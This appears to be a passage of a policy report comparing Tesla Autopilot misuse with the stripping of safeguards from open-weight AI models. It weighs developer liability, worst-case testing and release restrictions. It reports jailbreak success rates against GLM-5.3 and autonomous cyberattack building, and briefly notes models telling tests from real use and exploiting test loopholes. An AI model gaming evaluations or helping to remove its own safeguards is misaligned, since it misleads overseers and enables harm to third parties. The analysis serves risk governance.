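NHTSA has taken both sides of this argument. It initially counted Tesla's foresight of misuse in the company's favor. In January 2017 it closed its first investigation of Autopilot, opened after the fatal crash in Florida, without identifying a defect trend. It noted that drivers who ignored Autopilot's alerts now lost the feature for the rest of the drive. The agency also found that Tesla had anticipated misuse and allowed for it in the design, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA's Tesla Autopilot Death Investigation Comes to a Close* (2017).

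Seven years later it counted against Tesla. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency describes a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them, for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault, or Autopilot not being in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
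- In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 collisions with something ahead for which investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. Investigators could see how the driver responded in 135 crashes, and 82% of those drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

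These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the investigation was mostly not about circumvention. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between weak driver monitoring and a system that would take over much of the driving, and called Tesla an outlier among the companies it examined. The rival systems it tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane centering, whereas Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all.

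The crash count doesn't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than its rivals. Tesla gets automatic reports mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. Most rivals rely on customers to report crashes. NHTSA recognized this and relied on the circumstances of the crashes instead of comparing rates. Those circumstances are decent evidence that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes, but they don't show how many a better monitor would have prevented, which is the ΔP in Hand's test.

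In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It agreed to add warnings but disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek (2024), so the recall wasn't an admission that Autopilot had caused the crashes.

### Did the recall work?

Tesla delivered the fix as a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received it by January 2026. The update presumably cost little per car, so it would be easy to justify if it worked.

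The letter titled NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an optional setting under which overriding the steering also switches off the speed control, so that the driver notices
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- one-week suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings
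- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models

On April 25, 2024, the day NHTSA closed its main investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Cars with the update had already had 20 crashes of the same three kinds. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured, the agency couldn't find any difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new monitoring that follows activation. The optional setting was off by default in the recalled cars, and a driver who turned it on could easily turn it off again, even while moving, so nobody needed to circumvent it.

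Twenty crashes are weak evidence that the recall failed, though. A successful recall could reduce crashes without ending them, and the count doesn't adjust for mileage. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which would allow a much better comparison.

In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until September 4 to finish one of its answers, and the agency doesn't appear to have published a finding since. So the recall shows that a maker can reach nearly every car it has sold, but it hasn't yet been shown to have made drivers more attentive.

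### When the maker invites the misuse

A maker that encourages people to rely too much on its product shares the blame when they do. NHTSA criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control. Rivals mostly chose names with words like "assist" or "team".

In 2025, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, questioned Tesla about a feature that would recommend Full Self-Driving to drivers who seemed drowsy. Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times, and a drowsy driver may not be able to supervise the system. Topka also asked about two public statements from that August, one promising an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention" and the other promising fewer "nags".

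Fewer reminders could be an improvement if the camera had become better at recognizing attentive drivers, but the first statement sounds as if the car would simply let people look away for longer, which would weaken the safeguard. The statements are promises, so they don't establish what Tesla later changed. But a company that had recently recalled two million cars over weak controls would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee the effects of weakening them.

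Safety statistics can also encourage drivers to rely on a system. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal accused Tesla of exaggerating how safe Full Self-Driving is (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla had compared its own crashes involving airbags with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. The letter also cites a December 2025 report that a California judge had ruled Tesla's marketing of Autopilot deceptive. The senators, who relied heavily on a Reuters investigation, give good reasons to distrust the statistics but no evidence of how many drivers paid less attention because of them.

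Telling drivers to supervise also achieves less if the car doesn't warn them when its system is not working well. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving in glare, dust and similar conditions, covering about 2.4 million cars. The agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only just before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The investigation was still under way in August, when NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer some questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

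### A jury divides the fault

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to decide how much Tesla was to blame for a death in Key Largo, Florida, six years earlier. A man driving a Model S on Autopilot had dropped his phone and reached for it. The car drove through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The jury assigned him 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla responsible for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

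The verdict shows that a jury can find the user mainly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay damages. It doesn't bind other juries, and an appeal could change it. The driver also hadn't used a defeat device, so the case is a poor guide to what Tesla would owe if he had.

### The NTSB's call for a standard

The NTSB also named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each Ford crash. In the Philadelphia crash, it listed Ford's design as a contributing factor, because BlueCruise let the driver go about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Yet it asked Ford for changes after both crashes. It wants Ford to improve the driver monitor, keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and restrict speeding. An agency trying to prevent the next crash can ask whoever is best placed to act, even if somebody else was more at fault.

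In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The monitor would have to do at least three things:

- warn drivers whose short glances away from the road add up
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it
- time its alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible

The NTSB can only make recommendations. It had made a similar one in 2020, when it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop standards that would "account for foreseeable misuse". SAE never responded. NHTSA continued its research and presented some initial results in November 2025, but had made no progress toward a rule.

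A standard would reduce argument over what a company should have foreseen. Carmakers would know the minimum before selling a car, and a victim's family wouldn't have to prove from scratch that a better monitor was practical. But the standard could also let a company stop at the minimum, which is a problem if drivers learn to satisfy the new check as they did the old one.

The NTSB also wants cars to record what their automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Investigators needed Ford's help to determine whether the two Fords were in BlueCruise mode. Without these requirements, a maker that collects little information about misuse will find it easier to say that it didn't know.

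### Worst-case testing for models

Worst-case testing applies the idea of foreseeable misuse to open-weight models. Before publishing the weights, the developer removes the model's refusals or trains it for harmful tasks, as an attacker would, and measures what the altered model can do.

The clearest example is OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, the company trained it for misuse, treating the changes that outsiders might make to it as something it should predict.

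The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, would make such testing standard for the most capable open-weight models. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI has an interest in rules that still allow it to publish, but the framework also recommends holding some models back.

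Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people running ready-made tools to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer. They want developers to measure what the best-equipped group could get out of the model, because one such group can publish its altered copy for everyone else to use. They also recommend setting the danger threshold lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose developer can still filter requests and close accounts.

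The safety gap is the difference between what a model will do with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it widens as models get larger, so a reassuring test of a small model may be weak evidence about its larger successor. They recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any major change to a model's training, design or tools.

The results then help determine how to release the model:

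| Zone | Risk, allowing for later changes by others | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with added protections | Release in stages, or restrict access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone |

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's example of a cautious approach. Z.AI gave the model to vetted security partners first, then gave more people access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes largely from the company and omits what the evaluations found and whether the testers first stripped the model's safeguards. One release also doesn't show how common this caution was in 2026. A staged release gives defenders some time to prepare, but once the weights are public, Z.AI can't recall them as Tesla recalled its cars.

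Worst-case tests also show only what one team managed with the methods it had, so the real worst case may be worse, especially a year later. Bengio and colleagues add that safety testing before release has become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

A developer also has to decide what to compare the result with. Developers often use marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. If a free model already gives the same harmful help, another one may change little. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but the next developer can cite that release to justify its own. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate this way.

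NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers has a similar weakness. Tesla looked bad partly because its rivals had better monitors, so NHTSA would have found less to criticize if every carmaker's monitor had been equally poor. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, like the framework's red zone.

### A weak monitor or an altered tool?

When someone uses a model stripped of its safeguards to cause harm, the developer could be like a carmaker that sold a weak driver monitor, or like a toolmaker whose product a stranger altered.

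The drivers in the Autopilot investigation hadn't altered their cars, which worked as Tesla had designed them. The driver monitoring was too weak from the start. The equivalent for AI models is a jailbreak that works on the published version. The developer chose the refusal training and could have tested it against common tricks, so it is fair to ask whether the developer did enough.

A stripped model looks more like an altered tool. In product liability law, a maker can often defend itself by showing that someone substantially modified the product after it left the maker's control. Courts have disagreed about whether this defense holds if the maker could have predicted the modification. Developers of open-weight models can predict it, since stripped copies tend to appear after every major release.

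Whether stripping a model's safeguards counts as a substantial modification depends on what we measure. Stripping takes very little computing and greatly changes which requests the model will answer, but it has much less effect on the knowledge in its weights. The person who strips the model is responsible for the missing refusals, while the dangerous knowledge was usually there when the developer published the weights.

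Users who remove a safeguard and makers who could foresee its removal may share responsibility. Suppose a factory press has a guard that comes off with one screw, and the manufacturer knows that workshops routinely remove it. We would blame the workshop for removing the guard, but we would also ask whether the manufacturer could have built it into the machine.

What the developer of an AI model owes depends on the danger. Training a model to resist tampering mostly delays an attacker, so it may do little to reduce the chance of misuse. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data seems to work better and costs little, so a developer whose model could help with a biological weapon has a fairly strong duty to try it. If the altered model would still be dangerous, the developer should consider not publishing the weights, although that means giving up the benefits of openness. Scams need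 hardly any special knowledge, so no precaution short of keeping the model closed would do much to prevent them, and the person running the scam deserves most of the blame.

The developer owes less if somebody adds an ability the model never had, for example by training an image model on abuse images. But it can still test how easily people could add dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did. It also owes its business customers a warning that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. Such accidents are easy to foresee, though they aren't misuse, and warning customers takes almost no effort.

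European rules don't settle who is responsible when someone strips an AI model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that stripping isn't a significant modification under the AI Act. If so, the person who does it takes on none of a provider's duties. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

Lawmakers could classify stripping a model's safeguards as a significant modification, but doing so should not release the original developer from its duties, because only the developer can test the model before anyone else has it. The developer could remain responsible for the model it published, while whoever removed the safeguards is responsible for that change.

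Blaming developers only for risks they knew about would discourage testing. A company that ran a worst-case test and released its model anyway would have left written proof that it foresaw the harm, while a company that never tested could plead ignorance. It would be better to hold developers responsible for the risks a reasonable test would have found, so that they couldn't avoid blame by skipping the test.

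## How far the evidence carries over to open-weight models

Most of the evidence on how people remove safeguards comes from cars. Using it to predict what will happen to AI models is an argument by analogy. Such an argument infers that a feature of one thing is probably shared by another because the two are alike in other ways. Arguments of this kind have sometimes led to discoveries, but some are worthless.

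### What makes an analogy strong

A long list of similarities doesn't make an analogy good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of swans and line segments. "Has the same color as" works logically like "has the same length as", since in both cases if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that gives no reason to think lines of the same length do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

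In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal connections within each. In her view, an analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features help cause the predicted result in the familiar case. The analogy fails if someone finds a difference that breaks this connection in the new case. She also required the similarities to be directly observable, which would rule out many good analogies in mathematics and physics.

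Paul Bartha's 2010 version is looser. It requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the predicted one, and some reason to think the same kind of connection could exist in the new case. The connection doesn't have to be causal. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. Since metal points attracted electricity, he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the shared properties and the attraction.

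*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* fairly objects that Bartha's conditions still depend on ambiguous words such as "relevant" and "critical". Neither philosopher offers a formula for deciding whether a difference such as a driver's fear of crashing is critical. But they do show that for each prediction, we have to identify what produced the result in cars and check whether open-weight models have it too.

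The car evidence suggests that some users will remove safeguards, that somebody will package the removal for others, and that certain responses will help. Each prediction needs its own test, rather than a general judgment about whether cars and models are alike, because a difference between them can invalidate one prediction without affecting another.

### Will some users remove the safeguard?

Drivers disabled the seat-belt interlock because it got in their way, they could remove it, and the car still worked afterward. We can be fairly confident that the burden itself mattered, since drivers mostly left the brief reminder alone. A model's refusals also get in some users' way, and people can remove them without wrecking the model.

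The prediction passes Hesse's test, but it is almost unnecessary because thousands of stripped models are already online. The car evidence is more useful for explaining why those models exist, since it suggests that many of the people who want them are annoyed by safeguards rather than malicious.

The prediction is stronger for open-weight models because their safeguards mostly protect strangers rather than the user. If some people will give up a safeguard that protects their own lives, others will presumably give up these too.

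People also have more legitimate reasons to strip a model's safeguards than to disable a driver monitor. An attentive driver may want to silence a faulty monitor but has few other legitimate reasons to disable it. A novelist or a security researcher may remove a model's refusals because the stripped model can help with their work, and they have no reason to feel guilty about doing so.

The percentages from cars don't carry over to open-weight models. Drivers encountered the interlock every time they started the car, while someone who uses a model to write emails may never see a refusal. So the share of users who want a model without safeguards is probably much smaller than the share of drivers who wanted to bypass the interlock, but we can't estimate how much smaller from the car data.

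Research on how criminals obtain weapons or stolen credit cards might be a better guide to the behavior of people who want to cause harm than studies of bored drivers.

### Will somebody package it for others?

Car owners could buy ready-made devices for defeating driver monitoring because many people wanted to defeat it, few could build a device themselves, and supplying another device was easier than working out how to make one. The same is true of models stripped of their safeguards, and because models are much easier to copy than devices, there is much stronger reason to expect ready-made versions to be available.

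Stripped models also need less upkeep. Tesla can send a car an update that blocks a circumvention device, so the device's makers have to keep updating it, but the publisher of a stripped model can release it once and do no further work.

People will package a modification without being paid for each copy. A programmer published Tesla unlocking code online, and openpilot forks are free. This matters because people sold the interlock override and the Tesla modules for profit, whereas publishers usually give stripped models away. The analogy would fail if profit were the only reason people packaged car modifications.

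Rapid7, a cybersecurity company, describes a criminal market where sellers offer chatbots, collections of jailbreak prompts, hosted open-weight models and stolen accounts for closed models. Buyers mostly value the convenience, much like Tesla owners who bought a ready-made module.

Rapid7 also finds the market unstable and full of hype. Some products are ordinary public models sold at inflated prices, and many sellers disappear quickly or cheat their customers. Rapid7 sells protection against criminals, so its doubts about their products are more persuasive than its warnings would be. The prediction about packaging holds, but the package needn't contain a model with its safeguards removed, because a criminal with a stolen account and a good jailbreak may not want one.

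### Will the responses used for cars work?

This prediction has much weaker support, partly because the responses haven't clearly worked in cars and so can't show that similar ones would work for AI developers. NHTSA has published no finding that Tesla's 2023 recall made drivers more attentive, and the threat of prison may explain the drop in South Korean unlock attempts just as well as Tesla's shutdowns do.

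Even if every response had worked, most of them rely on something that a downloaded model lacks:

| Response | What it relies on in cars | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | The car contacts its maker | The model needn't contact anyone |
| Recall by software update | The maker can replace the old software | Old copies keep working |
| Seizing devices | Each car needs its own device | Other copies remain available |
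| Prosecuting users | The car has a registered owner and uses public roads | Police usually learn of the user only through another crime |
| Stopping sellers | Sellers have to advertise | Publishers also advertise, but may be anonymous or abroad |
| Making the safeguard less annoying | Many people remove it out of annoyance | Could satisfy annoyed users, but not malicious ones |

Visibility is an important difference between cars and open-weight models. A driver who hides a device from Tesla still has to take the car onto a road, where other people may notice that the driver isn't watching the road, while a person can use a stripped model at home without being seen.

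Publishing a stripped model is visible, however, so responses aimed at publishers and hosting sites are more likely to work than responses aimed at users. Testing a model before release doesn't depend on controlling it afterward, so the main obstacle in the table doesn't apply to such testing.

A mistake also lasts longer when a model can't be recalled. Cars with weak monitors eventually wear out, and connected cars get new software in the meantime. People will leave old AI models for better ones, but the files don't decay. If a model published this year could help someone make a weapon, a saved copy could still do so in ten years.

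*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes restoring some control through hardware. Chips could verify what people run on them and limit large computing jobs that nobody has verified. This resembles the panda, the device that holds openpilot's safety limits. But computers already in use don't have these chips, and the proposal would do little about a small model running on an old laptop. The paper also acknowledges difficult questions about civil liberties.

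### Average users and worst users

The two kinds of safeguard also differ in how much a partial success is worth. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that a country would have 10,000 crashes a year if nobody defeated driver monitoring. Now suppose that 1% of drivers defeat it, and that doing so triples their risk. If they drive as much as everyone else, they would have had 100 crashes and now have 300:

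extra crashes = 10,000 × 0.01 × (3 − 1) = 200

Halving the number of drivers who defeat the monitor prevents 100 crashes. It doesn't much matter which drivers stop, and those who keep defeating it don't cancel the benefit.

Now suppose that 20 people want a stripped model for an attack that could kill thousands. Each has a probability *p* of getting one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets it is

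1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

Suppose 20 people try to get the model, and each independently succeeds with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.5, at least one of them almost certainly succeeds. Reducing *p* to 0.05 lowers the expected number of successes from ten to one, which would be an excellent result for driver monitoring. But the chance that at least one person gets the model is still 64%. Lowering that chance to 10% would require a *p* of about 0.005.

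A public copy makes this worse, because the 20 chances are no longer independent. If whoever gets the model also publishes it, 64% becomes the chance that all 20 attackers can have it. The publisher could also be someone other than the attackers, such as a hobbyist who wants to write violent fiction and supplies them all by accident.

However, getting a model isn't the same as carrying out an attack. Suppose that each person who gets the model has only a 1% chance of succeeding with it, because the attack also takes materials, skill and luck:

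| Each person's chance of getting the model | At least one gets it | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, because of a public copy | 100% | 18% |
| 50% | Over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 64% | 1.0% |

In the last column, making the model ten times harder to get reduces the danger almost tenfold, much as it would with crashes. So the argument that a single determined person defeats the whole safeguard is strongest when the model is the main thing the attacker lacks. It is weaker for a biological attack, where the attacker still has to do the laboratory work, than for a cyberattack that an AI agent can carry out alone.

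The number of attackers matters too. With 200 instead of 20, the 1.0% in the bottom row goes back up to 9.5%. AI agents could add attackers by supplying skills that people used to need. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an earlier study in which participants mostly struggled with hacking challenges even with AI help. When the researchers later gave the same challenges to a coding agent running closed Claude models, it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. These were practice challenges, not attacks on real companies, but the results suggest that a lack of skill will exclude fewer people.

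Many harms from AI models are like car crashes in that each incident hurts a limited number of people. Preventing half of all scams, for example, prevents roughly half of the damage, so refusals that work only on casual users are still worth keeping. For a catastrophic attack, a developer has to consider the most capable person who might get the model, and the average user's behavior hardly matters.

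### What harm has there been?

The clearest evidence of harm from modified open-weight models is the child sexual abuse material that offenders make with them, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also documents. However, offenders often add a new ability to the model, so the harm doesn't come only from the lack of refusals.

Evidence about other crimes is less complete. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues consider AI's use in scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

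Much of the recent argument is about Z.AI's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build working computer attacks from start to finish without human help. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), it did so in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, so an independent test of the safeguards would be more convincing. Their result also complicates the praise Z.AI received for releasing the model in stages, since a company can release a model slowly and still give it weak refusals.

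If these numbers are right, many attackers wouldn't need to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. They could use the published version, just as an inattentive driver can use a car with a poor monitor without having to defeat it. Stripping the safeguards might save attackers some trouble, but it would add little to what they could do.

Blanco relays an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI in the newsletter Interconnects. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because investigators may never identify the model behind an attack.

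On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warns about software that people originally designed to test their own defenses, but that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency linked the lower cost of attacks to the wide availability of such software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorized access to models that companies run on their own servers.

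This is good evidence that open models are helping attackers. It doesn't show that stripping mattered, for several reasons:

- The agency emphasized that the models were cheap and capable. Martin's account doesn't mention altered models or missing refusals.
- Some attackers apparently used closed models through resellers, and nobody can strip a closed model's weights without having them.
- Requests from software made for security testing can look legitimate, so a model with its refusals intact might have complied.

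The rise that began in September may not be connected to the August release of GLM-5.3. Martin's account doesn't mention that model or any other, and the attack software could have become more popular for unrelated reasons.

Stripped models may still have contributed to the attacks. Investigators could find out by identifying the model used in each attack, checking whether anyone had altered it, and giving the same requests to the original version. If the original complied, the stripping made no difference. That last test would take little effort, though identifying the model could be very hard.

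The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and believes good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. This fits its position three weeks earlier, when officials described a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities without a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI seems to have helped attackers exploit old weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

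Attackers have also used closed models for serious work, so keeping weights private evidently doesn't prevent misuse by itself. ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude agents for 80–90% of each operation, with people stepping in for only four to six decisions per intrusion.

However, counting such cases would give a misleading comparison, since closed models may appear in more of the published cases partly because their developers monitor use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. Tesla's records have a similar bias, since they show unlock modules more readily than doll heads.

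### Should developers limit release?

Few people in this dispute openly call for a ban on all open-weight models, and the harder question is what to do about the most capable ones. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

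The best argument for holding back open-weight models is that a developer who waits can still publish later, while publishing can't be undone. Waiting may also help defenders. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organizations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos and was nearly as good at building attacks. That gap matches the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

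Holding back one model seems to give defenders extra months. They can do a lot in that time, although finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, and many organizations install updates slowly.

Opponents reply that defenders need open models too. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and the NCSC has judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defense. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a UK government trial in which nine public organizations used AI to find weaknesses for a month, at a cost of £13,000, and fixed all the critical ones. The trial shows that AI can help defenders at low cost, but not that they need to download the weights.

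A large bank or a government department can probably get special access to a closed model, while a volunteer who maintains a small free software project may not, so restriction would hurt the volunteer more. But an NCSC official recently warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't ready. If that is right, giving everyone the same model at the same time favors attackers for a while.

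The other main objection is that restriction concentrates power. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says that preventing this is the clearest argument for open models. Seger also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues on the risks of open weights, so taking those risks seriously doesn't require supporting restriction.

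*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI computing clusters. A country without such resources can't train its own advanced model, but it can adapt a small open one and run it on ordinary servers.

This is a strong objection to restricting open models in general. It is weaker against limiting only the largest and most capable models, which a country with few AI chips would struggle to run anyway. But large models help developers make better small ones, so such a limit could eventually slow improvements to the models that poorer countries use.

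*The Open-Weight Paradox* also argues that restriction pushes activity to places where nobody can supervise it. One of its examples is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips before American authorities dismantled it. This proves that some people evade controls, but not that the controls failed. Many drivers evaded the seat-belt interlock, yet belt use remained much higher in cars that had it.

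The comparison with the interlock works for chips, because smugglers have to move each one, but not for published weights, because one copy is enough. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at certain points, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

A limit in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish. Most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American limit alone would cover few of them. China's policy is unsettled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech, Xi Jinping both encouraged open source and called for security and control.

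Some Americans would rather compete with China's open models. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. A good, safer model could win over businesses and ordinary users, but not attackers, who can pick whichever model has the weakest refusals.

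danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the urgent danger comes from leading companies using their own private models to build ever more powerful ones, and that stopping this doesn't require banning open weights. This may well be right about which danger is greater, but the smaller one remains. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs a company that sells AI chips. Because so much money is involved, the arguments deserve more weight than who is making them.

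Withholding a model's weights could work better than Tesla's regional lock on Full Self-Driving did, at least until another developer publishes an equally capable model. Delays in approving Full Self-Driving encouraged drivers to bypass the regional lock, but those drivers already had the hardware in their cars and only needed to get past a software restriction. When a developer doesn't publish a model's weights, the public has nothing to unlock. Someone would have to steal the weights or train a similar model, and both are much harder than installing a module in a car.
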